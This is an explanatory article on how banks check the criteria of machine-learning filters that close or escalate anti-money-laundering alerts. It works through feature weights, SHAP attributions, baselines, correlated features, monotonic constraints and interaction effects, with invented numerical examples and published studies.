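# Checking an AI's Criteria for Escalating Bank Alerts Against Expert Judgement and Regulatory Risk

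## How banks sort alerts and where AI comes in

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. Much of this money passes through ordinary bank accounts, so most countries require banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so software checks them first. The software raises an alert when a customer's transactions may be suspicious, and an employee decides whether the alert deserves a fuller investigation. Banks have begun to use AI for part of that decision.

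US institutions sent the authorities a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, almost 8% more than the year before, according to Thomson Reuters. A much larger number of alerts did not lead to a report.

### From transaction to report

If a café owner in Utrecht pays €10,500 in cash into a business account, the bank's monitoring system checks the deposit against a list of rules, each of which sets a condition for an alert. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a Dutch Banking Association white paper on practice in the Netherlands, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. The café owner's deposit would trigger this rule simply because the amount is over the limit. Dutch banks run these checks after the transaction, so the money would already be in the account.

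An analyst then opens the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists what an alert typically contains: the rule that triggered it, the surrounding transactions, what the bank knows about the customer (industry, owners, earlier alerts) and the bank's own guidance on reading warning signs. During triage, as this step is known, the analyst can close the alert as harmless, keep the customer under watch, or escalate the alert, which means passing it on for fuller investigation. If there was a street festival that weekend and takings were similar a year earlier, the analyst would probably close the café's alert. Several more deposits just under €10,000 at other branches would favour escalation, because splitting cash to stay below a limit, called structuring, is a well-known laundering technique.

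An escalated alert becomes a case. An investigator may ask for invoices, look into the other parties to the payments or contact the customer. If the bank still cannot reasonably rule out money laundering or terrorist financing, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the report and passes anything it finds suspicious to law enforcement. (Dutch banks file "unusual activity reports" until July 2027, when an EU regulation replaces them with SARs.) Few SARs lead to visible police work. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* cites figures from US institutions that keep count, which reported that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their SARs.

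FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives SARs, divides this path into six stages. The first four are maintaining a monitoring system, reviewing its alerts, turning some alerts into cases, and deciding whether a case calls for a SAR. Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* points out that FinCEN's cost estimates cover only the last three stages and so omit alert review, the work banks most want to automate.

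Humans still decide whether to report. Dutch analysts make that decision whether or not a model was used earlier, and the EU regulation of 2027 will require meaningful human intervention, according to Boffa's *Dutch Banking Association (NVB) urges lenders to embrace AI for transaction monitoring*. Belgium's central bank, the NBB, goes further. Under its *Analysis of atypical facts and transactions*, automated systems alone cannot determine suspicion, and the NBB requires human analysis for decisions to close a case as well as decisions to report it. On a plain reading, this is hard to reconcile with software that closes alerts by itself. A bank that wanted to use such software in Belgium would presumably have to argue that an alert is only a signal and that the duty of analysis begins later.

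### How many alerts are false

An alert that turns out to have an innocent explanation is a false alarm, or false positive. *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (Advisense, 2025) gives the most recent figure, 85 to 95% of all alerts. Advisense, a consultancy, published the range alongside a survey on AI in Swedish finance but states no method for it, so it is best read as an industry estimate. Oztas's doctoral thesis (2024) puts the rate for rule-based systems above 95%. Nordic banks told EY (2025) that high false positive rates were still a problem and that they expected more alerts over the next two years. These sources support only a rough estimate that nine in ten alerts are false alarms.

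Even a careful count of false alarms would depend on what a bank treats as a true alarm. If every SAR counts as one, a bank that files SARs freely will report fewer false alarms without being any better at finding launderers. Court (2026), speaking for the US banks' lobby, told Congress in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* that penalties for accidental omissions push banks into over-reporting.

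### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

The AI is mostly supervised machine learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in past examples whose outcomes the bank already knows. Each example is an old alert, which the bank's data scientists turn into a row of features. A feature is one input to the model, such as the amount of cash a customer deposited in the past week. Features can indicate higher or lower risk. Regular payments to government agencies and years of stable behaviour, for example, indicate lower risk.

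The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Banks use several labels: whether an analyst escalated the alert, whether the bank filed a SAR, and whether it ended the relationship with the customer. The Dutch Banking Association considers none of them a gold standard. They all record what staff decided at the time, not whether a crime took place.

After training, the model takes the features *x* of a new alert and returns a score *s(x)*, usually an estimate of the probability that the alert is a true hit. The bank sets a threshold *t*. The system closes the alert if *s(x)* < *t* and otherwise sends it to an analyst. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would close a café alert that scores 0.02 without anyone opening it.

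Where to put the threshold is a choice about which mistakes to accept. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 100 deserve investigation. At a low threshold the model closes 600 alerts and loses 5 of the good ones. Analysts now find 95 worthwhile alerts among 400, so precision, the share of the alerts they read that merit the effort, has risen from 10% to about 24%. Recall, the share of worthwhile alerts that reach an analyst, is 95%. At a higher threshold the model closes 800 alerts and loses 20. Precision climbs to 40% and recall falls to 80%. (The numbers are invented; the direction of the trade is general.)

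In 2020 Jullum and colleagues published results from a test of a model at DNB Bank in Norway. According to the summary in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), the model cut manual reviews by 51% but detected only 80% of suspicious cases. The Dutch Banking Association mentions 95% recall as an example of a target a bank might set, and asks banks to decide openly how much missed suspicious behaviour they will tolerate.

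Banks can use such a model as a filter or as a generator. A filter, which the Dutch white paper calls a noise reduction or triage model, scores alerts that the rules have already raised and removes those least likely to matter. It cannot catch laundering that no rule flagged, and its typical mistake is to remove an alert that the rules were right to raise. A generator scores every customer within its scope and raises its own alerts. It can detect combinations of behaviour for which nobody wrote a rule, but it raises no alert for customers it scores too low.

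Filters appear to be the more common of the two. The French banking supervisor, ACPR (2025), described the most frequent use of AI in this field as ranking alerts to eliminate those unlikely to reach closer examination. ACPR (2026) lists reducing false positives among the uses that its joint guidelines with the French intelligence unit recognise. In Singapore, models that prioritise alerts were in live use when ACIP published *Industry Perspectives on Best Practices* (2024). Adoption is still partial. In a Chartis Research survey, a little over 20% of banks had AI fully operational in money-laundering monitoring.

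### The filter at DBS Bank

One of the fuller public accounts of a working alert filter is about DBS, a Singapore bank and the largest in Southeast Asia by assets. It appears in the *Compendium of Use Cases*, in which the PDPC, Singapore's data protection authority, shows how companies apply its voluntary framework for AI governance. DBS's conventional system produced too many false alerts, so the bank built the AML (anti-money laundering) Filter Model to pick out predictive signs of suspicious transactions and reduce the number of alerts that staff had to review by hand.

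Development and testing took almost two years. DBS drew the data from its banking systems, surveillance systems and past suspicious activity reports, and documented the source of every item. To limit bias, it used complete sets of alerts instead of samples and back-tested the model on past alerts that were not in the training data. It then ran the old and new processes in parallel until it had confidence in the results.

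| Stage | Alerts | Customers | Period | Alerts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | about 8,000 | about 4,000 | one year | about 670 |
| Back-testing | about 4,500 | about 3,000 | six months | 750 |
| Parallel run | about 4,600 | about 2,500 | four months | 1,150 |

The last column is calculated by division, and the case study does not explain why it rises. The rise could reflect new rules, more customers or a change in behaviour. The bank validated the model on a heavier flow of alerts than the one used to train it, which made the test tougher. The training data may also have contained few truly suspicious alerts. If DBS's false-alarm rate was similar to the Swedish estimate, between 400 and 1,200 of the 8,000 training alerts were true ones.

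When the model at DBS is highly confident that an alert is false, nobody reviews it. When its confidence is low, staff review the alert, and they review alerts with a high risk rating in detail. The Singapore framework calls this arrangement "human-over-the-loop", meaning that people supervise the system and can step in but do not make each decision.

Two committees at DBS oversee the model. The Responsible Data Use Committee, made up of senior leaders, oversees a three-stage check on legal and data quality matters, on the bank's own principles for data use (which DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* dates to 2019) and on technical standards. The Global Rules and Models Committee assesses every rule, model and change of score settings that DBS uses to detect financial crime. It reviewed the model's data analysis, evaluation and deployment plan, and the head of legal and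 compliance gave final approval. Since then, DBS has compared the model's metrics every month with benchmarks from training, back-testing and the parallel run. Its machine learning team reviews the model more fully every six months, and any adjustment goes back to the Global Rules and Models Committee. DBS reports to senior management, the board and the Monetary Authority of Singapore through a monthly dashboard.

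DBS does not disclose the details that matter most for judging the model's criteria. The case study doesn't name the features or give their weights, which determine how much each feature moves the score. It also omits the confidence level at which an alert goes unread, the share of alerts that the model closes, and any error rate. DBS says it withholds details for security, because a launderer who knew the surveillance mechanism in detail could arrange transactions to avoid it. That is a fair reason to withhold weights from the public, but it does not apply to supervisors or internal reviewers. DBS says it can explain to them how the model arrives at a rating, though outsiders cannot check this.

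### Why good test results are not enough

A model can do well on every test in that sequence and still rely on criteria that no investigator would defend. For example, an overstretched team might close nearly all its alerts on small import firms during the training year to clear its backlog. The model would then learn to give small import firms lower scores. If the bank tested it on later alerts from the same team, its predictions would match the team's decisions and the results would look excellent. Accuracy alone is an even weaker guide, because a model that closes every alert is right 90% of the time when nine in ten alerts are false.

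The second difficulty begins once the filter is live. While analysts still read every alert, the bank can compare each of the model's verdicts with a human one. Once they stop reading the alerts the model dismisses, the bank can find mistakes among them only by going back and sampling them. Monthly monitoring only partly helps, because any metric that needs an analyst's verdict can cover only the alerts an analyst opened. Complaints won't expose the mistakes either, because a launderer has no reason to object when the system closes an alert. By contrast, HSBC, in another case from the same compendium, uses a model to score loan applications, and an applicant who objects to a refusal triggers a review of the score.

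Bank lobbies want to shorten the period in which banks run old and new systems side by side. Court objects that US banks have to do this without a clear reason, and the Dutch Banking Association holds that a parallel run should not be a default requirement. Running two systems is expensive, but the overlap is the easiest opportunity to see what a new model gets wrong. Reviewers may also have fewer written human reasons to compare with the model's, because under US Treasury guidance of October 2025, which Court welcomes, banks need not document a decision not to file a SAR.

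To find out whether its model closes alerts for good reasons, a bank therefore has to compare the model's criteria with something other than the labels that produced them. One standard is expert judgement, meaning what experienced investigators consider risky when they assess an alert. The other is regulatory risk exposure, meaning the money-laundering and terrorist-financing risks that the bank faces and must legally control, assessed by likelihood and impact.

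## What the weight of a feature means

A bank has to express its model's criteria as numbers before it can compare them with expert judgement or regulatory risk. Data scientists usually call these numbers feature weights, but they use "weight" for three things: a coefficient in the model's formula, the importance of a feature across all alerts, and the contribution of a feature to the score of one alert. The three can rank features differently, so a manager who hears that the model "gives little weight to transfers abroad" needs to know which one the speaker means.

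### Coefficients, importance and contributions

Suppose a bank scores its alerts with four yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: unusual cash (*C*), transfers to a high-risk country (*G*), a new account (*N*) and regular tax payments (*T*). The model, whose numbers are all invented, is

log-odds = −4 + 1.2*C* + 0.9*G* + 0.6*N* − 0.8*T*

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −4 to about 1.8%.

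A feature's coefficient is the number that multiplies it. Unusual cash adds 1.2 to the log-odds of a true hit whatever the other features are, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Regular tax payments have a negative coefficient and cut the odds by more than half.

To find out what each feature contributed to one alert's log-odds, the bank needs a baseline, usually the average alert. At this bank, 30% of alerts involve unusual cash, 20% a high-risk country, 25% a new account and 50% a customer who regularly pays tax. Putting those averages into the formula gives log-odds of −3.71, or a probability of about 2.4%.

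Now take an alert with unusual cash and transfers to a high-risk country, on an older account with regular tax payments. Its score is −2.7, or about 6.3%, so at the example threshold of 5% an analyst would see it. If the features are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the others, each contribution is the coefficient times the distance between this alert and the average:

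- unusual cash: 1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.84
- high-risk country: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.72
- new account: 0.6 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.15
- regular tax payments: −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.40

The contributions sum to 1.01, which is exactly the gap between −2.7 and −3.71.

A feature's importance summarises its contributions across all alerts. A common measure is the average size of those contributions, ignoring sign. For a yes-or-no feature with coefficient *b* that is present in a share *q* of alerts, this average equals 2|*b*|*q*(1 − *q*).

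| Feature | Coefficient | Importance | Contribution to this alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cash | +1.2 | 0.50 | +0.84 |
| High-risk country | +0.9 | 0.29 | +0.72 |
| New account | +0.6 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Regular tax payments | −0.8 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

High-risk transfers rank above tax payments by coefficient and by contribution to this alert, but below them by importance. Half of all alerts have the tax feature, so it separates more alerts from one another. The new-account feature has a positive coefficient but a negative contribution, because this account is not new. A reader therefore cannot tell from the sign of a contribution whether more of the feature raises the risk.

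Coefficients can mislead if the formula has the wrong shape, even though they look like the safest of the three because anyone can read them off the formula. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model began to give weight to features unrelated to the outcome. The simulation was medical, but a bank that fits straight lines to curved risks should expect its model to give weight to irrelevant criteria in the same way.

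### Shapley values

Many models have no coefficients to read. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and the same feature may appear in dozens of them. To obtain contributions from such a model, data scientists often use SHAP, a family of methods that applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

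φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *d* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score to expect from the model when only the features in *S* are known. With nothing known it is the baseline score, and with everything known it is the actual score.

The weight of feature *i* is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed. The alert's features are revealed one at a time, starting from the baseline, and the average is taken over every possible order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Four features have 24 possible orders, and a given feature comes first in a quarter of them.

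Taking the features in the order cash, country, new account, tax moves the example alert's score from −3.71 to −2.87, −2.15, −2.30 and finally −2.70. Each feature's step is the same size in any other order, because the effects in this model add up. When features interact, the size of a step depends on which features came before it, and averaging over all orders splits the joint effect between the interacting features.

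Lundberg and colleagues give the main argument for this rule. Among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature contributes nothing, and the method is consistent, meaning that a feature's contribution cannot fall when the model is changed to give that feature more effect. An older shortcut for tree models followed an alert's path through each tree and credited each change in the score to the feature at that fork. This shortcut was not consistent, so a bank using it to compare two versions of a model could see a feature's contribution fall after the feature had become more influential.

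The drawback is the amount of computing, because a model with 30 features has more than 500 million sets *S* for each feature. General-purpose SHAP methods therefore sample some of the sets and estimate the rest. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, avoids sampling by using the structure of the trees. It follows the alert's branch where a tree splits on a known feature. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. If 70% of training alerts had no unusual cash, the "no cash" branch gets a weight of 70%. The algorithm tracks all the sets in one pass through each tree and then adds up the results from the trees. For the kidney disease data in their study, a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach similar precision.

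TreeSHAP is exact in that it has no sampling error, but its results still depend on how *v*(*S*) is defined. The TreeSHAP software uses the branch-weighting version by default and also offers a version that treats the features as independent. The two can give different numbers for the same alert, so a bank's records should state which one it used.

### Baselines

The average alert is only one possible baseline. The table below shows the same alert and model with two others. One is an imaginary alert with none of the four features. The other is the average of the alerts that analysts escalated last year. Of those alerts, 80% had unusual cash, 60% a high-risk country, 40% a new account and 30% regular tax payments (these figures are also invented).

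| Baseline | Baseline score | Cash | Country | New account | Tax | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alert | −3.71 | +0.84 | +0.72 | −0.15 | −0.40 | +1.01 |
| No features present | −4.00 | +1.20 | +0.90 | 0.00 | −0.80 | +1.30 |
| Average escalated alert | −2.50 | +0.24 | +0.36 | −0.24 | −0.56 | −0.20 |

This alert stands out for its cash when the bank compares it with all alerts. When the bank compares it with escalated alerts, the cash is unremarkable, transfers abroad are the main reason for concern, and the customer's tax record has the largest weight. Both sets of weights are correct, because each measures how the alert differs from a different group.

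The SHAP tutorial *Explaining a simple OR function* has a starker example, in which a toy model predicts that everyone who is young or female survives a disaster. For a young boy, being young contributes +0.14 and not being female contributes −0.14 when the baseline is survivors, but both contribute zero when the baseline is young women.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, objects that analysts often use a random sample of the training data as the baseline population because it is convenient. He argues that the question should determine the baseline, and proposes using real past cases that the model scored close to a chosen reference level, which can be the average prediction or a decision threshold. A decision threshold suits triage well. Measured from a threshold of 5%, or log-odds of −2.94, the contributions would sum to only 0.24 and would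 show why the alert stayed open instead of closing. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also ties the baseline to a changed outcome, and adds to each contribution a sign for the direction in which the feature would have to move.

### Correlated features

The calculation so far assumed independent features, but real features are correlated. For example, new accounts have no long record of tax payments, and customers who deposit a lot of cash tend to make many deposits.

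Suppose the bank also records whether a deposit was a round sum (*R*). The model ignores *R*, but in this bank's data *R* is present exactly when *C* is. How much *R* contributes to the example alert depends on how *v*(*S*) is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two definitions, which agree only if the features are independent. The interventional version fills in unknown features from the baseline population without regard to the known ones, so cash receives its full 0.84 and round sums receive nothing. The conditional version fills them in from cases that share the known values. Learning that the deposit was a round sum then reveals that the cash was unusual, so each feature receives 0.42.

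The interventional version is the better starting point for checking the model's criteria, because a feature that the model does not use should get a weight of zero. However, it scores combinations that no customer could have, such as a month-old account with five years of tax payments, and nobody knows whether the model's outputs are sensible for them. The conditional version avoids impossible customers but can present a feature as a criterion when the model never uses it.

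Correlation also affects what the model learns. If *C* and *R* always occur together, then 1.2*C*, 1.2*R* and 0.6*C* + 0.6*R* produce identical scores for every alert, and which one the model learns is close to arbitrary. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models, changing only the random seed, and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, income may rank as the top factor after one training run and the ratio of debt to income after the next.

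They also proved that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can at once match both models, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. Gradient boosting exaggerates chance differences between correlated features, because the feature that the first tree happens to pick absorbs most of the signal they share. In their idealised case, that feature appears 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, it appears about 2.8 times as important.

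Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the feature importances of at least 25 retrained models, which cut the rate of reversals below 1% and shows near-identical features as ties. The average helps a bank learn what its data support, but it does not describe the one model that is closing the bank's alerts, which may well rely on cash and ignore round sums. That model's own importances are the right ones to report for it, with a note that the order within a correlated set could change at the next retraining. Reporting the set as one feature group removes the arbitrary order.

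### Units and rare features

A coefficient depends on the feature's unit of measurement. If the model uses the amount of cash instead of a yes-or-no feature, a coefficient of 0.00008 per euro and one of 0.08 per thousand euros describe the same model. Comparing either number with the coefficient for a count of transfers would be meaningless. To make coefficients comparable, statisticians multiply each one by its feature's standard deviation, the typical spread of the feature's values. Contributions don't depend on the unit, since €15,000 above the average adds 1.2 to the log-odds whether the model uses euros or thousands of euros.

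SHAP values change when data scientists alter the form of a feature rather than its unit. Splitting the cash amount into three bands turns one feature into three, each with its own contribution, so cash may drop out of a list of the top five features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that such choices alter SHAP values even when the model is held fixed.

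The meaning of a contribution also depends on the unit of the score. A contribution of 0.84 in log-odds raises the average alert from 2.4% to about 5.4%, but would raise an alert at 50% to about 70%. Contributions reported in log-odds are therefore not comparable with contributions reported in probability.

Averages also obscure the effect of rare features. Suppose the model had a fifth feature, a court order freezing the customer's assets, with a coefficient of 3 and a frequency of one alert in a thousand. Its importance would be 0.006, less than 3% of the importance of a new account. Yet in an alert where it appears, it would multiply the odds by about 20 and decide the outcome. A reviewer who read only the importance list would conclude that court orders hardly affect the model's decisions.

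Lundberg and colleagues found a medical equivalent in health data on 14,407 Americans, where contributions calculated for each person revealed strong but uncommon risk factors for death. This matters to a bank because some of the risks it must control, such as terrorist financing, show up in very few alerts. Listing each feature's largest contributions next to its average, or averaging only over the alerts in which the feature is present, would make rare but strong features visible. These figures may still be unreliable, because a feature that occurs in eight of 8,000 training alerts gives the model little to learn from.

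### Checking the direction

The simplest test of a feature's weight checks its sign and ignores its size. Before seeing the model, experts say whether more of the feature should ever lower the risk. More transfers to high-risk countries presumably should not, all else being equal, while for regular tax payments the expectation is reversed, and more of them should not raise the risk. Some features, such as account age, have no fixed direction, because a new account is a warning sign, but so is a ten-year-old account that suddenly becomes active after years of inactivity.

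Data scientists can then test the model directly by taking a sample of alerts, raising one feature in each while leaving the others unchanged, rescoring the alerts and counting how often the score moved the wrong way. Feature contributions are a poor substitute for this test, as the new-account row showed.

If the test finds a pattern in the number of transfers to high-risk countries in a month, the cause might be the overstretched team described earlier, which closed nearly all its alerts on small import firms.

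| Transfers in a month | None | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on log-odds, as learned | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect with a monotonic constraint | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A monotonic constraint is a condition, set before training, that the score may move in only one direction as a feature increases. If the score may only rise, then for any two alerts *x* and *x′* that differ only in feature *j*, with *xⱼ* ≤ *x′ⱼ*, the constraint requires *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x′*). In the table, this prevents the effect from falling from 1.3 to 0.7. The closest allowed fit gives both bands the same value, which is their average, 1.0, if the bands contain equally many alerts and the model is fitted by least squares.

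In a model with coefficients, the constraint forbids a negative coefficient for that feature. In boosted trees, the algorithm checks every split on the feature. It rejects a split that would give 0.3 to alerts with few transfers and 0.1 to alerts with many, but accepts one that would give 0.1 and 0.3. In a common implementation, it then uses the midpoint, 0.2, as a limit for later splits, which cannot give values above 0.2 on the branch with few transfers or below 0.2 on the branch with many. Each tree therefore satisfies the constraint, and so does their sum.

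The constraint did not recover the true risk of customers with six or more transfers, and it lowered the score of those with three to five. A model can also satisfy the constraint by giving the feature no weight. If the constraint covers the number of transfers but not their average size, the model can still lower the score of import firms through the average size. Sometimes a feature moves the score in the wrong direction because the model lacks information. If very large cash deposits lower the score because most of them come from supermarkets, the better remedy is to give the model the customer's industry.

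### Whether explanation methods agree

A bank's choice of method matters little if different methods give the same contributions for the same model. The evidence on this is thin for money laundering, and what exists suggests that the methods may disagree.

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) studies fraud in 590,540 online card payments. It applies two SHAP explainers to the same LSTM, a neural network that reads transactions in sequence, and compares their feature rankings on 200 cases. The rank correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, so the two rankings resemble each other loosely. Uddin and Aziz interpret the figure as agreement on about half the rankings, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the share of rankings that match.

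To test whether the ranking of features was stable, they drew 30 samples of 200 payments each. They used Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the rankings agreed across samples.

| Model | Explainer | Kendall's *W* |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | TreeExplainer | 0.99 |
| LSTM | DeepExplainer | 0.50 |
| Transformer | GradientExplainer | 0.51 |
| Graph neural network | KernelExplainer | 1.00 |

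Uddin and Aziz point out that the perfect result for the graph network, which learns from links between payments, came from an explainer that ranked 64 internal quantities of the network, not the 431 original features. No investigator could interpret those quantities. The comparison between tree models and the other neural networks is more useful, and it favours tree models for any bank that has to document its criteria.

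A stable ranking is not necessarily faithful to the model. Uddin and Aziz tested faithfulness by removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest. XGBoost's AUC (the chance that it scores a random fraud above a random honest payment) fell by 0.19, so those features mattered. The reverse test, which keeps only the top five, is hard to interpret. They call the LSTM's figure of 0.49 near chance, but XGBoost's was 0.50, and the LSTM's figure for ten features is slightly negative, which an AUC cannot be.

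Another comparison in the same study helps show why good test results are not enough. The LSTM and XGBoost separated fraud from honest payments about equally well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87, but their feature rankings had a correlation of −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the difference in rankings may come from the explainers, since each model had its own.

The closest evidence on money laundering is *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering* (Pousette and Rosendal, 2024), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. Pousette and Rosendal trained a graph neural network on simulated data with 100,000 accounts and about 1.7 million transactions, then explained it with three methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one account. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and GraphSVX extends them to neighbouring accounts. Among the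 five to ten features with the largest weights, sign agreement was about 40% to 50% for every pair of methods except SHAP and GraphSVX. Agreement on exact rank was only 10% to 20%.

Sign agreement counts the features that both methods rank among the largest and give the same sign. With a figure of 45%, many of the features in the remaining 55% will be missing from one of the two lists, so the methods do not necessarily contradict each other on them. Such mismatches were likely here because 18 of the 31 features were summaries of transfer amounts, such as the mean, median and maximum of incoming payments, and near-duplicates like these easily swap places in a ranking. Pousette and Rosendal could not determine which method was right because they had no reliable record of the true importances.

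Even a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and reran SHAP with new random samples as the baseline population. In one example from credit data, two runs for the same rejected applicant had no feature in common among their top three. Explanations of neural networks varied more than those of trees, and confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. The usual measure of stability, the numerical distance between two sets of contributions, did not capture much of this variation, because a tiny change can reorder features that are almost tied. A bank can make its reports repeatable by fixing the sample, but the explanations would still depend on an arbitrary draw, so a larger sample or one chosen on Hentschel's principle is better.

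Some researchers propose checking different kinds of explanation against each other. *Explainable artificial intelligence models for detecting suspicious bank transactions* (Narasapuram, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations built into a model with explanations computed afterwards, using synthetic data on money laundering and fraud. Agreement is mildly encouraging when the methods rest on different assumptions, but two methods that share a baseline can agree and both be misleading.

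### The impossibility theorems

The most general objection to contributions is a proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) that a class of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

This can happen even in a model with one feature. Suppose that feature is cash, which has five equally common levels, and an alert is at level 2.

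| Cash level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score in model B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an average score of 1.6 and give the alert a score of 2, so cash contributes +0.4 in both. But more cash raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. Someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell which model produced it.

The theorems assume that the method is complete (its contributions add up to the gap between score and baseline) and linear (if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs). SHAP satisfies both conditions. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to change its behaviour near one case and compensate elsewhere, leaving the contributions unchanged. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Tree models are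 open to the same ambiguity, because a small decision tree could represent models A and B, which are step functions. Linear models are exempt, because dividing a contribution by the alert's distance from the average gives the coefficient.

The result shows that models can behave this way, but it doesn't estimate how often real ones do. It also applies only to people who look at nothing but the contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly, as the direction check does. One extra query, for the score at level 3, distinguishes model A from model B. A monotonic constraint on cash would have ruled out model B before training.

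Other papers trace the problem to different causes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions of single features fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and argues for using contributions of groups of features instead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces known flaws of SHAP to its choice of *v*(*S*) and proposes corrected scores that use a different *v*(*S*).

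Defenders of these methods have mostly replied on practical grounds. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar rejects the reasoning that often follows from the theorems, though he does not discuss the theorems themselves. He argues that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm, and that showing it misleads in some scenario is no more reason to give it up than one electric shock is to give up toasters. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and it fits poorly with the disagreement measured on fraud and laundering data.

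His technical point is stronger. In a linear model, SHAP values reproduce the coefficients. In an additive model, where each feature has its own curve, plotting the SHAP values of many cases against the feature recovers that curve. The same plot would distinguish models A and B, because the contribution of cash rises from −1.6 to +1.4 in A and falls from +1.4 to −1.6 in B. Contributions from many alerts can therefore show the direction of a feature's effect, which a single contribution cannot. Molnar concedes that the plots become harder to interpret once features interact.

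## How combinations of features are checked

The example model adds up its four features, so each one has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the others are. Investigators often reason differently. Unusual cash at a café may come from a good weekend, and a transfer to a high-risk country may pay a coffee supplier, but the two together could mean that someone is using the café to move criminal cash abroad. Suppose the bank's model has learned this and adds 1.5 to the log-odds when both features are present:

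log-odds = −4 + 1.2*C* + 0.9*G* + 0.6*N* − 0.8*T* + 1.5*CG*

The new term is an interaction. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) says that two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For two yes-or-no features, four cases are enough to check whether they interact. The table gives these cases for an older account with regular tax payments.

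| Case | Log-odds | Probability | Probability without the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.8 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Unusual cash only | −3.6 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| High-risk country only | −3.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Both | −1.2 | 23.1% | 6.3% |

The four-cell test combines the four scores into one number:

interaction = *s*(both) − *s*(cash only) − *s*(country only) + *s*(neither)

In log-odds, the interaction is −1.2 + 3.6 + 3.9 − 4.8 = 1.5. It would be zero without an interaction term. Three features interact jointly if the interaction between two of them depends on the third. For example, cash and country might reinforce each other only on new accounts. Testing for this takes eight cases, one for each combination of the three features being present or absent.

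### Why a list of single weights can mislead

Imagine a second bank whose model treats the two warning signs as overlapping, so that the second one adds little once the first is present:

log-odds = −4.18 + 1.8*C* + 1.8*G* + 0.6*N* − 0.8*T* − 1.5*CG*

If both banks have the same mix of alerts and the features are independent, a reviewer who only checks weights one at a time cannot tell the two models apart.

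| | Reinforcing model | Overlapping model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of unusual cash | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Importance of high-risk country | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Importance of regular tax payments | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Importance of new account | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Score with neither cash nor country | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Score with cash only | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Score with country only | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Score with both | 23.1% | 5.3% |

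Both models also pass the direction check, because adding either warning sign always raises the score. An expert panel that approved the first list of importances would have to approve the second. Yet the two models' scores for the alert that most needs attention differ by a factor of four. At a threshold of 5%, an analyst would see that alert under either model, but at 10% the overlapping model would close it.

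### Agreeing on the scale

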